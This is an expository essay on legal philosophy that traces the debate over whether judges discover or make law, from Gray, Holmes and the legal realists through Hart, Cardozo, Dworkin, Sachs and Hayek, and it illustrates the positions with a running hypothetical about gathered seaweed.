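The American law professor John Chipman Gray, in *A Realist Conception of Law*, praised Austin for insisting that law is something that actually exists and not an ideal, but thought it far-fetched to treat judges' rules as tacit commands of the legislature. He compared the legislature to a man who hires an architect, who builds the staircase the way he always does. The owner could have objected but never thought about it, so it would be odd to call the staircase his creation. Gray found it just as odd to credit the legislature with a rule that judges took from earlier judges, from Coke or from their own sense of sound morals.

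Gray defined the law as the rules that courts lay down for determining legal rights and duties. He treated statutes, precedents, customs and moral principles as sources from which judges draw those rules, not as the law itself. Even if the highest court consisted of "half-a-dozen old gentlemen", he thought they took their rules from sources that were often very general and permanent, rather than simply pleasing themselves.

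One of Gray's targets was Friedrich Carl von Savigny, the nineteenth-century German jurist who held that law lives in the common consciousness of a people. Gray pointed out that a contract made by letter was complete in New York when the acceptance was posted, but in Massachusetts only when it arrived. He wrote that not one in a hundred people in either state had any idea about the matter. Savigny held that once law becomes complicated, trained jurists represent the people. Gray replied that jurists represent popular ideas of law only in the way that doctors represent popular ideas of medicine, while the popular mind "carries a piece of sulphur in its waistcoat pocket to keep off rheumatism".

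The example of the letters is hard to answer if judges are supposed to find popular custom, but it is not an objection to the view that they find lawyers' custom. The comparison with doctors even supports this second view a little, because doctors know things about illness that their patients do not.

Gray's other target was James C. Carter, a New York lawyer who had led the opposition to a proposed civil code there and who described judges as discoverers of the law. Gray asked what the law had been in the time of Richard the Lionheart, who reigned in the 1190s, on a telegraph company's liability to the addressee of a message. He foresaw the reply that there can be no law about a natural force before anyone has discovered it, so he added an example that needed no technology. A seller ships goods, learns that the buyer cannot pay, and tells the carrier not to deliver them. Gray asked what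 the law on that had been under William the Conqueror.

These examples show that the common law has not always contained an answer to every question. But someone who believes that judges find the law needs to claim only that it contained an answer when the dispute arose. Rules can develop without anyone enacting them, as the conventions for ending an email politely did. By the time of the first telegraph case, courts could reason from centuries of decisions about carriers and careless workmen.

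Gray's reservoir example is a better test, because it concerns a single moment. Henry Pitt builds a reservoir with all proper care, but it bursts and floods the land of his neighbour, Thomas Underhill. Suppose this happens in both Utah and Nevada, and neither state has a statute, a decision or a custom on the subject. Utah's court follows an English case, *Rylands v. Fletcher*, and makes Pitt pay. Nevada's court refuses to do so, and each ruling becomes the law of its state.

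Gray asked what the law in Nevada had been a week earlier, and considered three answers. If it was the opposite of what the court went on to decide, the court did not discover it. If it was the same, then a rule that nobody could have known had always applied up to the state line but not beyond it. The third answer, which he accepted, was that there had been no law on the matter.

Gray reached this conclusion partly by assuming that Nevada had nothing for a judge to find. If lawyers in both states already accepted principles about dangerous things on land, someone who thinks judges find the law would say that one of the courts had misapplied those principles. Gray thought it a contradiction to say that Underhill had a right before the case and turned out not to have it. But courts sometimes fail to recognise rights that people have, as when a judge believes the wrong witness.

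Gray's real example has the same weakness. In 1849 the highest court of Massachusetts held that a stable-keeper could not sue a man who had hired a horse on a Sunday to drive to one place and driven it to another, treating the horse as his own. The court overruled that decision in 1871. Gray argued that if stable-keepers had the right to sue in 1845, the first court did not discover the law, and if they lacked it, the second court did not. That is correct, but it shows only that at least one of the courts was wrong, and Blackstone never said that courts were always right.

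Gray had a better argument, about the consequences of a mistake. If Newton had miscalculated the earth's orbit, the earth would have kept to the same path. If every doctor declares that a man has yellow fever when he has German measles, he still has German measles. But the sheriff enforces what judges decide even if they get the law wrong, so if they rule that the owner of a burst reservoir must pay, he must pay.

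Defenders of the declaratory theory could call a decision "conclusive evidence" of the law. Gray answered that evidence nobody may contradict is no longer evidence, because it has replaced what it was supposed to prove.

This is a strong objection wherever a precedent binds even a judge who is sure the precedent is wrong. It has less force against a court that can overrule its own decisions, because that court treats them as evidence it may reject. It also has less force against Hale and Blackstone, who wrote before precedent had become so strict.

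Gray suggested that courts keep saying that they discover the law because they do not want to admit that they apply new rules to past events. He thought they had little to be embarrassed about, because people marry, buy land and go into partnership with only a vague idea of the law, so for most of them nearly all of it is retroactive in practice. That weakens Bentham's complaint about the dog, though not for a bank or a manufacturer that took legal advice and relied on it.

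### Holmes and the gaps

Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., who sat on the US Supreme Court from 1902 to 1932, also drew on Austin. In *The Path of the Law* (1897) he treated law as a prediction of what courts will do. Gray noticed that this changed the answer to his own puzzle. If the law is whatever rule the courts *will* follow, then Nevada did have law on reservoirs before the ruling, though nobody yet knew what it was. The facts about Nevada are the same on either definition, so to that extent Gray and Holmes were disagreeing about how to use the word "law".

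Holmes's most famous attack on the idea that judges discover the law is in his dissent in *Southern Pacific Co. v. Jensen* (1917). A dock worker had died while unloading a ship in New York, and his family had won compensation under a state statute. The Supreme Court threw out the award by five votes to four, reasoning that the statute interfered with the uniformity of the general maritime law, a largely unwritten body of rules for ships and sailors. Holmes objected that the common law is "not a brooding omnipresence in the sky", but the voice of some identifiable sovereign. He thought a court should be able to say which sovereign made an unwritten rule before letting that rule defeat a statute.

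The target here was general law, meaning unwritten law treated as common to many jurisdictions and belonging to no single state's courts. The Supreme Court later turned against it in *Erie v. Tompkins* (1938). But identifying the sovereign behind a rule does not show that its judges invented the rule. New York could tell its courts to enforce the customs of its harbour. The resulting law would belong to New York, but the judges would still have to find out what those customs were.

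In the same dissent Holmes wrote that "judges do and must legislate, but they can do so only interstitially", that is, in the gaps between existing rules. He compared this to physics, saying that judges can move molecules but not whole masses. As an example, he said a common-law judge could not call the doctrine of consideration historical nonsense and refuse to enforce it.

This concession brings Holmes closer to Hale than the phrase about the sky suggests. Holmes accepted that most of the law already existed when a judge came to decide a case, while Hale had admitted that a judge faced with an obscure clause in a will might have little to guide him but good sense. They would still have disagreed about what to call the judge's contribution in cases that existing law didn't settle, and perhaps about how many such cases there were.

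### Did they attack a caricature?

Several scholars think that Bentham and Austin won their argument by misdescribing Blackstone's view. Beswick collects their replies, including one that says the two men were "attacking a straw man" and another that calls it a "calumny" to say Blackstone thought the law was fixed for all time and only waiting to be discovered. Blackstone discusses many changes in the common law in the *Commentaries*, and even celebrates the inventions of the practitioners who brought some of them about. On this reading, judges can keep their oath to put the law above their private views even as the law changes.

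The reply answers Austin's joke about a law that has existed from eternity, and it largely answers the example of the telegraph company. Lobban adds that Bentham never engaged with the subtler theory that Postema finds in the common-law tradition, in which law rests on conventions that develop over time. But Lobban also doubts that common lawyers thought this way. If he is right, Bentham can hardly be blamed for not refuting the theory.

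The reply does not work for Blackstone's account of overruling either. If custom changes, a decision can be right when a court gives it and out of date twenty years later. This may have happened to the Massachusetts rule about hired horses. But Blackstone's later judges declare that the old decision "was not law", which means it was wrong from the start. He explained how custom changes and how courts correct their errors, but not how a court should treat a decision that had once been right, or what it owes to someone who relied on that decision before the custom changed.

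## Realists and Hart on judges' choices where the law runs out

Holmes thought judges made law only in the gaps between existing rules. In the 1920s and 1930s a group of American lawyers, most of them law professors, argued that the gaps were wider than they looked, because a judge can often find respectable authority for more than one result. Their view, which became known as legal realism, holds that legal rules often don't determine the outcome of a case, so judges' choices and circumstances help explain it.

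Leiter (1997), in *Rethinking Legal Realism*, argues that most realists held a milder view than the one many people attribute to them, which is that judges do whatever they like and find a legal excuse afterwards. He quotes half a dozen lawyers who describe the realists in roughly this way. The realists agreed that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case. They did not think the law was uncertain everywhere, and were chiefly interested in litigated disputes, especially those that reach an appeal court. These disputes are a small and unusual group, since a client with a hopeless case has little reason to pay for an appeal.

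In 1928 the realist Herman Oliphant gave the example of promises not to compete. Courts found ways to enforce these promises when the seller of a business had made them to its buyer, and to strike them down when an employee had promised not to compete after leaving his job. A lawyer who noticed this could predict the results by asking who had made the promise.

### One precedent, two readings

In *The Bramble Bush*, Karl Llewellyn (1930), who taught law at Columbia, told beginning students that they would have to learn two contradictory ways of reading a case. The strict reading starts from the principle that a court can decide only the dispute in front of it, so the case stands for no more than its facts required. On the loose reading, the case stands for whatever rule the court announced, however broad. Lawyers use the strict reading to get rid of precedents they dislike and the loose one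 to build on precedents they like, often in the same brief.

Suppose the judgment in *Marsh v Dunn*, the driftwood case, contains this sentence: "Whoever gathers what nobody owns, and marks it, makes it his own." A few years later, a farmer named Pell rakes seaweed into heaps above the tide line, plants a flag in each heap and goes home for the night. Before he returns, a neighbour named Rudd carts the seaweed away and spreads it on his own fields, and Pell sues him.

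A judge who reads *Marsh* loosely quotes the sentence. Nobody owned the seaweed, Pell gathered it and marked it, and so Rudd must pay.

A judge who reads *Marsh* strictly looks at what happened to Marsh, who had planks too heavy to carry and left them only while she fetched a trailer. The appeal court could have decided for her without mentioning other goods or longer absences, so its sentence about whatever "nobody owns" went further than the case required. Pell could have brought a cart, but he left the heaps overnight. The judge rules that a mark protects a gatherer only while he is fetching transport, so Rudd keeps the seaweed.

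Neither judge broke the rules of precedent. The strict ruling meets both formal limits on distinguishing, as the six-week ruling did. Llewellyn wrote that whichever reading a later court chooses will be "respectable, traditionally sound, dogmatically correct".

He also told students to ask what part of a precedent even a hostile court would have to follow. If the next gatherer marks a pile of driftwood and goes straight to get her trailer, no honest reading of *Marsh* supports the man who takes the wood. So the precedent settles some disputes but not all of them.

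Someone who thinks judges find the law could reply that judges are not free to choose between the readings. Coke would have asked why a mark should make anyone an owner, and whether that reason applies to seaweed left overnight. The realist argument succeeds only if the reasons behind the precedents sometimes conflict too.

In *The Nature of the Judicial Process*, lectures he gave while he was a judge on New York's highest court, Cardozo (1921) used *Riggs v. Palmer* to show how judges choose between conflicting principles. A young man had murdered his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance under the will. One principle required courts to give effect to a valid will, and another barred civil courts from adding to the punishment for a crime. Both favoured the murderer, but the court instead followed the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Cardozo thought it did so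 because the judges were convinced that this principle led to justice.

Jerome Frank, a New York lawyer who later became a federal judge, made a similar point about logic in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930). His example was a teacher whom a school board would hire only if he agreed to stay out of a teachers' union. A court could deduce that the board should win. It could also deduce that the board should lose, from the premises that public officials may not discriminate unreasonably between applicants and that the board's demand was unreasonable discrimination. Logic does not determine which premises the court should start from. That is true, but the existing law may still support one premise much better than another. The realists' case depends on how often the law supports both about equally.

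### Llewellyn and Frank on predicting judges

Llewellyn published *The Common Law Tradition* in 1960, partly to reassure lawyers who had lost confidence in the appeal courts. *A Study of “The Common Law Tradition”* (Becht, 1962) reports that he listed sixty-four ways in which courts treat a precedent, half of them ways of following it, and said the list was incomplete. Yet he did not conclude that judges were unpredictable. He also described fourteen influences that steady the courts, such as the body of doctrine that appeal judges share and the fixed record of facts they work from. He thought the most important influence was the judge's office itself, which presses whoever holds it to be honest and impartial and to handle precedents faithfully.

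Llewellyn also listed the forces on the other side. Doctrine often supports either result, and judges sometimes respond to facts outside the record. But he thought that a lawyer who understood how judges see a type of situation could often predict what they would do. In a sample of Illinois cases, he counted thirty-nine simple citations of earlier decisions as authority and only fifteen uses of the other techniques. The sample is small, and a judge who simply cites a case may still have made a choice, but the count does not suggest that these courts constantly escaped from precedent.

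Frank paid more attention to the individual judge. Quinn's *The judging process and the personality of the judge* quotes a passage in which he wrote that if the judge's personality is "the pivotal factor in law administration", the law may vary with it. Leiter complains that later writers mistook this for the view of the whole movement, although Frank himself knew it was extreme.

Frank also tried to explain why lawyers believe that law is certain. Drawing on Jean Piaget's studies of children, he compared this belief to a child's wish for a world without chance or novelty. He thought lawyers shared an emotional need with children, not that they were stupid. But this explanation tells us little about the law, because people can want certainty where it already exists. They may badly want to know when their taxes are due, for example, and they can look up the date.

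The disagreement between Llewellyn and Frank affects what a reader can learn from precedents. If Llewellyn was right, the choices in the law reports mostly reflect habits that judges share, but on Frank's view they may reflect which judge happened to hear the case. Statistical studies of judges can help decide between the two views.

### Hart's settled core and doubtful margin

Hart, the Oxford philosopher who based law on the shared practice of officials, thought the realists had exaggerated. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he argued that every legal rule has a core of settled meaning and a margin of doubt, which he called the penumbra. His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle or a toy car, because general words are vague at the edges and the people who made the rule did not think of every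 case.

Rules drawn from precedents also have margins. The rule in *Marsh* clearly covers marked driftwood whose gatherer has gone to fetch a trailer, but it is unclear whether it covers Pell's seaweed.

Hart held that where a dispute falls in the margin and no other legal source settles it, the law has run out. The judge still has to decide the case. As Beswick summarises Hart's position, the judge must then rely on values or principles from outside the law, and so makes law by filling the gap.

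In 2002 an English judge, Mr Justice Munby, faced a real dispute of this kind. He had to decide whether a Victorian statute that made it a crime to supply poison to procure a miscarriage covered the morning-after pill. According to the Open University's *Judges as legislators*, he insisted that he was deciding only whether supplying the pill could be an offence under the statute, not whether the pill was right or wrong. He ruled that it was not a crime. The legal writer David Kelly objected that in reaching his legal decision the judge had done exactly what he was trying to avoid. Kelly's remark is fair if the statute and the legal materials around it left the point open. If they settled it, the judge could answer the legal question without answering the moral one. Showing which is true requires an argument about those materials.

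Hart also read the realists as defining law as a prediction of what courts will do. He objected that, on this definition, a judge who wonders what the law is must be trying to forecast her own behaviour. Leiter thinks this criticism made realism a laughing stock among English-speaking philosophers. He also thinks it was mistaken, because the realists were describing how judges decide cases, not defining the word "law".

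Without that misunderstanding, Hart's view is fairly close to that of the moderate realists. Both accept that the law settles many disputes and that judges choose in others. They differ more about where the doubt comes from. Hart traced it mostly to the edges of rules, whereas Llewellyn thought that even a precedent that looked firm could leave room for doubt, because judges had two legitimate ways of reading cases.

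### Cardozo's four methods

Hart explains when judges have to choose, but says little about how they do it. Cardozo had tried to describe this from his own experience. He wrote that when precedent does not settle a case, a judge can develop the law in four directions.

He called the first of these the method of philosophy, meaning following a principle to its logical conclusion. When a house burned down after the owner had agreed to sell it but before the buyer took title, most courts made the buyer bear the loss. They reasoned that equity, the body of law that grew up in the Chancery courts, already treated him as the owner. For ordinary goods the seller bore the loss, and Cardozo did not think fairness explained the opposite result for houses.

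A judge using the method of history keeps a rule close to its origins. Cardozo thought this suited land law, because nobody could work out the different kinds of estate in land from the idea of ownership alone. A judge using the method of tradition looks to custom, which he thought had by his time become more useful for applying rules than for creating them. For example, a jury deciding whether an employer took ordinary care has to consider how careful people usually are.

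A judge using the method of sociology asks what justice and the welfare of society require. Judges once accepted that a man could deliberately harm someone else in the way he ran his business, and the standard example was a fence built out of spite. As more disputes arose, the results began to look wrong, and by Cardozo's time most judges said that deliberate harm needed a reasonable excuse.

Cardozo favored logic by default, because similar cases should have similar results, but he let social welfare prevail when the need was great enough. He did not think judges could discard a rule whenever they thought of a better one. He had no formula for weighing the methods against one another, and admitted that his summary might seem "weak and inconclusive". The summary is not much help in predicting how a judge will decide Pell's case. It is more useful as testimony from an experienced judge that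 legal materials can support several different outcomes.

Cardozo concluded that judging "in its highest reaches is not discovery, but creation". But he also said that his duty might be to put into law the convictions of the men and women of his time rather than his own. A judge who did this would make a new rule but find its content in the community. Cardozo doubted that judges could do it reliably, because a judge's idea of the spirit of the age was too often only the spirit of the group in which birth, education or occupation had placed him. He hoped that judges' eccentricities would balance out. One judge's timidity may offset another's impatience for change, but this can't correct an outlook that nearly all judges share.

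### Lord Reid's fairy tale

In England, the best-known judicial attack on the declaratory theory is Lord Reid's 1972 lecture to law teachers, *The Judge as Lawmaker*. Reid said that people had once thought it almost indecent to suggest that judges make law, but that "we do not believe in fairy tales any more." In his telling, those with a taste for fairy tales seemed to imagine that the common law lay hidden in Aladdin's cave and that a new judge learned the magic words on his appointment. They explained a bad decision by saying that the judge had muddled the password and opened the wrong door.

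The joke is no fairer than Austin's was to Blackstone, who expected judges to study for years. Reid did not think judges could make whatever law they liked, either. According to Hodge's lecture (UK Supreme Court, 2019), Reid thought judicial lawmaking was rightly limited by the need to be impartial between the parties.

Bingham (2006), in *The Judges*, a lecture given while he was the senior law lord, praised Reid's frankness but thought that the declaratory theory was already dead. He wrote that nobody could reconcile it with the House of Lords' announcement in 1966 that it would depart from its own decisions when that seemed right. But departing from precedent does not by itself contradict the theory, since Blackstone also let later judges reject a mistaken precedent. The announcement's wording is harder to reconcile with Blackstone's view, because it referred to the "proper development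 of the law" as well as to injustice in particular cases.

Bingham had better evidence in the cases that divided the House of Lords. It held by three votes to two that taxpayers could recover tax they had paid under a mistake of law, and by the same margin that solicitors who were slow to draw up a will owed a duty to the woman who lost her bequest as a result. Bingham wrote that there were good arguments on both sides and that, unless Parliament intervenes, the judges' choice "determines what the law shall be".

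A split vote is a problem for anyone who thinks that judges find lawyers' custom, because a custom exists only if people accept it. If five of the most senior lawyers in the country hear full argument and still divide three to two, the profession has probably not settled the point. The split does not prove that there was no right answer, since intelligent people disagree about questions that have one. The judges might still be looking for a moral or legal principle, which can be correct even if many lawyers reject it.

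### Dworkin's objection and Hart's reply

Ronald Dworkin, an American philosopher who succeeded Hart in his Oxford chair, argued that judges do look for such principles, and that the principles are part of the law. They bind the judge even when the rules don't settle a case. He also used *Riggs* as an example, but he thought the court had applied a principle the law already contained, that nobody may profit from his own wrong. The judges had a duty to give that principle the weight it deserved. In a hard case, Dworkin argued, the judge should look for the answer that best fits and justifies the law as a whole. Beswick quotes his claim that a judge's duty even then is "to discover what the rights of the parties are", and not to invent new ones after the event. Beswick, who thinks the declaratory theory and judicial lawmaking are compatible, adds that the later Dworkin compared judges to novelists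 who each write a chapter of the same book, and who have to respect the earlier chapters but choose how the story continues.

Hart replied in a postscript to *The Concept of Law*, published in 1994, after his death. He admitted that he had said too little about principles, but argued that principles conflict and support different analogies with past cases. A judge who has consulted all of them may still have to choose, as a conscientious legislator would, so principles delay the choice without removing it. Hart denied that this left judges free to do as they pleased, because they must give general reasons and work within many constraints. He also pointed out that Holmes, Cardozo and Reid had all said the law leaves some cases open. He answered the complaint that new rules are unfair to the loser by arguing that where there was no clear law, nobody had a settled expectation for the court to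 upset.

In Pell's case, the principle that people should keep what they work for favours Pell, and the principle that a public beach is open to everyone favours Rudd. Dworkin would say that one of these fits the country's law better, and that a good enough judge could work out which. Hart would say that the law may not settle the question. It would be hard to test which of them is right, because if two careful judges disagree, Dworkin can say that one made a mistake and Hart can say that both were choosing.

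The dispute matters less to someone who has only the judgments to read. Even if every hard case has a right answer, the judgment records what the judges thought it was, and they may have been wrong. Under Dworkin's theory, a reader can have more hope that the answers are sound, but still has to rely on the judges' sense of which principles matter most.

### Routine cases and leading cases

If Hart and the moderate realists are right, the record of past decisions mixes routine cases, in which judges applied settled law, with leading cases, in which they chose how to settle a doubtful point for later courts.

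Cardozo thought that most of the cases in his own court could reasonably be decided only one way. In another large group, the rule was clear and the judges had to work out how it applied to the facts, such as whether a driver at a railway crossing had looked for trains. The decisions in the remaining cases, a small but significant share, would affect the future of the law, and he thought that good lawyers could make a plausible argument for either side in many of them.

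The small share of cases in which judges must choose has most of the influence. Cardozo said that his court would typically affirm the plainest cases without writing an opinion, so those cases leave later lawyers little to cite. Lawyers cite the case that settled a doubtful point, which often comes from a high court. Hundreds of routine decisions may then apply it, accurately stating as law a rule that began as a judge's choice.

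Such a choice can change the result of other cases, as one American lawsuit shows. A man sued a car manufacturer after a defective car injured him, and won. A federal appeal court reversed the verdict, holding that the manufacturer owed him no duty because he had not bought the car from it. The trial judge followed that ruling and dismissed his claim at the second trial. Meanwhile New York's highest court, in an opinion by Cardozo, had held in a case about a different manufacturer that there could be such a duty. When the first lawsuit returned to the federal appeal court, the judges followed the New York decision, overruled their earlier one and reversed the dismissal.

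Llewellyn would have objected to drawing too sharp a line between routine and leading cases. Courts also change the law while appearing only to follow it, for instance by gradually shifting the meaning of a word or classifying facts differently. Becht reports that Llewellyn considered these barely noticed changes more important in the long run than the famous cases. If so, judges also make some choices in routine decisions, though each is small and harder to see.

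The choices in leading cases can also depend on chance. Only seven of the ten judges on Cardozo's court sat at a time, and he wrote that a close case might go one way one week and the other way the next, depending on which seven heard it first. The other judges then had to follow the decision even if they disagreed with it.

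## Modern defences of the view that judges find law

In 1991 the American law professors Richard Fallon and Daniel Meltzer wrote that it would be "only a slight exaggeration" to say that there were no Blackstonians left. Stephen Sachs quotes them in *Finding Law* (2019), which defends the idea that judges can find unwritten law. He thinks lawyers gave up this idea for two bad reasons. The first was Austin's claim that every law must have a maker. The second was the argument, made by the realists and Hart, that existing law leaves some cases open, so judges have to make law to decide them.

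Sachs's defence of the view that judges find law doesn't rely on the claim that they discover moral truths, or on Dworkin's view that every legal question has a right answer. He assumes for the sake of argument that law rests on social facts and that some legal questions have no right answer, and he accepts that judges are fallible and sometimes biased. If judges can find law even on those assumptions, his opponents have less to object to.

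### Rules that nobody enacted

A statute might settle a tied local election by a single hand of five-card draw poker. If the candidates disagreed about whether three of a kind beats two pair, a judge would have to rule. The answer would depend on the rules of poker, which no legislature or court laid down. A judge who ruled that two pair wins would be mistaken about poker, and players would go on using the same rules.

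Sachs uses this example to show that a rule can have definite content without having an author. Standard English is another case. Teachers, copy editors and dictionary writers know it better than most people, but none of them has the authority to revise it. Someone grading a national English exam has to apply the shared standard, not her own preferences. Sachs thinks a legal system could put its judges in the same position, as experts who report the law and may not improve it.

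An unwritten rule can have a famous wording. Gray, who denied that judges discover the law, wrote the classic one-sentence statement of the rule against perpetuities. He had no power to enact it, but lawyers adopted his sentence because it summed up what they already accepted. Sachs argues that the sentence is good law only as far as that summary is accurate.

Not every common habit is a rule. John Dickinson, an early twentieth-century legal scholar, asked whether milkmen would create a custom if they regularly adulterated their milk. The traditional answer, which Sachs accepts, is that a custom needs both a widespread practice and a sense among its followers that they ought to follow it. Lawyers call this sense of obligation *opinio juris*. Unlike a baby who happens to push a chess bishop diagonally, an adult who makes the same move can cite the rule if someone challenges her.

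Customs also change without anyone having the authority to change them. The first American to leave the *u* out of "behaviour", perhaps a printer, may have done so by mistake, but enough people followed that the new spelling became correct. The editor of *Vogue* may bring narrow ties back into fashion, but only by influencing people, since no rule of fashion lets her decide how wide ties should be. Sachs says the same about judges. Lord Mansfield's rulings may have led later lawyers to accept a doctrine, but it is law today because lawyers still accept it.

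Austin would have answered that poker and spelling are not law, and that a custom becomes law only when a court adopts it. Sachs replies that courts themselves depend on custom. A judge's order would have no effect if other officials did not habitually treat such orders as binding, and no court could have created that habit by ordering it. If one unwritten rule can be law before any court has announced it, others can be too. A court can have the final say in a case without having made the rule it applies, just as a basketball referee makes final calls under rules he did not invent.

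### Whose customs count?

It is harder to say whose practice makes the law of a country than whose practice makes the rules of poker, where players mostly agree. Greenberg (2016), in *The Moral Impact Theory, the Dependence View, and Natural Law*, argues that legal obligations are the genuine obligations, typically moral ones, that exist because of what legal institutions have done. In another work, quoted by Sachs, he complains that telling lawyers to look to customs does not take them very far, because they would still need to know whether to look to the customs of ordinary people, ordinary lawyers or only an elite. Matthew Adler, another law professor, similarly suggests that if no single community sets the dress code for Manhattan, perhaps none sets the law for the United States.

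Sachs answers that most New Yorkers, however they dress themselves, could pick out the subway passengers in professional dress. One practice often dominates the rest, fairly or not, and people who don't follow it can still identify it. In law, the dominant practice is the one that teachers, writers and practising lawyers share. The historian David Ibbetson, whom Sachs cites, says that medieval and early modern English law rested on the customs of lawyers, not those of the English people as a whole.

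On this defence, precedent is a record of lawyers' norms. Sachs says these norms belong to society too, but he grants that they might be terrible. Even a perfectly accurate record of them would therefore be weak evidence of what most people consider fair.

Greenberg has a deeper objection, which would apply even if everyone agreed on whose practice mattered. Courts make people pay for certain benefits that it would be unjust to keep for nothing. Every past decision fits a rule requiring this, but also fits an otherwise identical rule that lapses on 31 December 2049. Past practice can't determine which rule is the law, so Greenberg thinks that facts about value, such as the importance of fairness or democracy, must determine it. Sachs replies that the same puzzle arises for every custom. All the chess anyone has ever played is consistent with a rule that bishops stop moving diagonally in 2050,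 yet people still know how a bishop moves.

This reply works against strange rules that no lawyer would propose. It is less useful when lawyers could seriously propose either of two readings, as with the strict and loose readings of *Marsh v Dunn* in the dispute over Pell's seaweed. If the profession is divided between them, there may be no custom on the point to find.

*Article III Lawmaking* tries to make the search more definite by arguing that common-law rules have three marks: they continue the existing body of customary law, the people they govern have received and approved them, and they suit those people's customs outside the law. Applied strictly, the second and third marks would make precedent a record of society's norms as well as lawyers', but a court would then need evidence of what people outside the profession approve of. If it treated their silence as approval, almost any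 long-standing rule would qualify.

### Deciding a case without making law

Suppose lawyers are divided about seaweed and the judge has no law to find. She still has to rule for Pell or Rudd. Hart would say she makes law by doing so. Sachs says that she makes a decision, and that the legal system's other rules determine its force.

He compares precedent to a lawsuit about a road accident. A driver who loses may be barred from arguing in a later case that his light was green. The court will treat the light as red, but the first judgment did not change its colour. Similarly, a system of precedent can require judges to treat an earlier ruling as a correct statement of the law, whether or not it was.

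American courts already work like this in some respects. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit covers Maryland but not Delaware, so its rulings on police searches bind federal trial judges in only one of the two states, though the same constitutional amendment applies in both. Lawyers speak of "the law of the Fourth Circuit" without supposing that the Constitution changes at the state line. Similarly, an American court applying Japanese law may get it wrong, and lower courts may have to follow the mistake, but this doesn't change the law of Japan.

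This gives Sachs an answer to Gray, who objected that evidence nobody may contradict is no longer evidence. A binding precedent replaces the law only for the judges whose job is to follow it. Other people and higher courts can still say that the precedent was a mistake.

However, the Constitution has a text and Japan has its own officials, and an American court's ruling can be wrong by those standards. On Sachs's account, a common-law rule rests only on the practice of lawyers. He accepts that if lawyers follow a mistaken precedent for long enough, their practice changes and the mistake becomes the custom. The judge's ruling then becomes law because other lawyers have accepted it, not because she had the authority to make it law.

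His best argument concerns the gaps in the law that judges supposedly fill. Nobody has a list of the questions the law leaves open, and a point may look open until someone finds an old authority that both sides had missed. If a court made law when it decided the point, finding the authority later should be irrelevant, just as finding an old treatise would not repeal a statute. But the discovery is a reason to reconsider if the court only gave its best answer. Courts do sometimes reconsider decisions for this kind of reason, which is easier to explain if they were trying to find the right answer.

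The distinction also limits what judges may do. Suppose the law makes a question depend on seven factors, but trial judges would find a three-factor test much easier to apply. A court with the power to make law could adopt the shorter test for convenience, but Sachs says that a court without that power could not sacrifice accuracy in this way. It could use a checklist to organise its thinking, but it would have to remember that the list might be a bad guide to the law.

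Rudd pays for the seaweed on either theory, and the difference between the theories matters little to a reader of the law reports. If lawyers had no shared view about seaweed, the ruling in Pell's case does not record one. The judge made a choice, and later courts repeat it because they must follow precedent. Sachs gives good reasons to think that such a choice need not count as law, but those reasons do not make it anyone's custom. He also does not say how many precedents are of this kind, since his argument is only about what is possible.

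### Hayek on putting practice into words

Sachs does not need to explain where customs come from, as long as they exist. The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek had tried to explain their origin in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, whose first volume appeared in 1973.

Hayek started from the fact that people can follow rules they cannot state. Most people know unfair play when they see it, but he doubted that anyone had ever put all the rules of fair play into words. A community can live by such rules for generations, and someone has to state them only when people disagree. The chief or judge who does so hopes that both sides will recognise the rule as one they already follow. But his wording usually leaves out some parts of the practice and adds things that were not in it, so he may alter a rule he means only to report.

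Hayek's judge asks what each party could reasonably have expected of the other, given how people generally behave in their situation, not what would be best for the country or what the government wants. Marsh left her planks on the beach because she expected the stone to protect them while she fetched her trailer. If beachcombers generally respect the stone, her expectation was legitimate, and Dunn should have known the custom even if nobody had told him. But the law can't protect every expectation. A shopkeeper may have counted on keeping his customers, but he has no claim against a rival who opens across the road, even if the rival knew the new shop would ruin him.

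Expectations sometimes conflict, and sometimes no practice covers the case. Pell may have thought that a flag would protect his heaps of seaweed overnight, while Rudd may have thought that anything left on a beach until morning was free to take. Hayek accepted that the judge then has to supply a rule, which must fit the existing rules and help strangers make plans that do not conflict. He described this task as an intellectual puzzle in which the judge's sympathies have no place.

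But Hayek was inconsistent about how many solutions the puzzle has. In one passage he allowed that there may be more than one, and in another he wrote that there will usually be only one right solution. Where there are several, the judge has to choose. He also admitted that no judge can foresee all the consequences of a new rule, so even a judge who wants only to preserve the existing order has to experiment. He thought law could never have developed fully without judges who laid down new rules, but he regarded them as servants of an order that nobody had designed.

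Of the modern defences, Hayek's gives the strongest grounds for treating precedent as a record of society's norms. On his account, the rules begin in the dealings of merchants, neighbours and strangers, and a judge's improvements are unlikely to last unless other people find in them something they already half knew. But he made a large exception for the law between masters and servants, landlords and tenants, and creditors and debtors, which he wrote had largely followed the views of one side. In the first two of these areas, nearly all the judges had once come from that side. He wanted legislatures to correct such rules, because courts often cannot reverse case law that has gone a long way in one direction.

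Hayek also argued that useful rules spread because the groups that follow them do better than other groups. This may be true of customs that people can abandon, such as the trading practices of a medieval fair, but it is less convincing for rules that courts enforce. If beachcombers tire of an informal custom, they can stop following it and it will fade. Once *Marsh* is a precedent, anyone who ignores it risks paying damages, so the rule may survive for a long time without suiting anybody. Many members of a group may also dislike a rule that helps the group prosper.

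### Shared reasoning and natural law

Hayek's judge looks mainly at what people do. Gerald Postema, the philosopher whose reading of Hale was disputed by Lobban, gives equal weight to the reasons for doing it. *Article III Lawmaking* reports his view that custom and reason were the "twin foci" of the seventeenth-century English idea of common law. In Postema's account, common law is a process of practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do. Lawyers look beyond the rule a court announced to the reasoning that supported it, and they extend that reasoning to new cases. Sachs notes that Postema considers this account incompatible with the orthodox versions of both natural law and legal positivism.

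A judge who followed this approach in Pell's case would ask why the court protected Marsh, rather than what the words "whoever gathers what nobody owns" cover. If the court did so because people should be able to finish a job they have visibly started, she would ask whether a farmer who goes home for the night is still in the middle of one. Her answer need not appear in any earlier case, but she doesn't simply invent it, because other people can test it against reasons they already accept.

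On Postema's account, precedent would record society's norms if society really shared the reasoning. He thinks the classical common lawyers believed that society did share it, and that people accepted the rules as reasonable and expected their neighbours to do the same. But nearly all the people who reason in the law reports are lawyers. If Lobban is right about Hale, the reasoning that Hale's judge shared was also the legal profession's.

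Other defenders return to natural law, meaning moral principles that hold whether or not any society accepts them. According to *Finding Law*, Allan Beever argued in 2013 that past supporters of the declaratory theory took the common law to include natural law. Since judges don't make natural law, a court that relied on it to correct a harsh old rule could change the outcome for the parties without thinking it had made any law.

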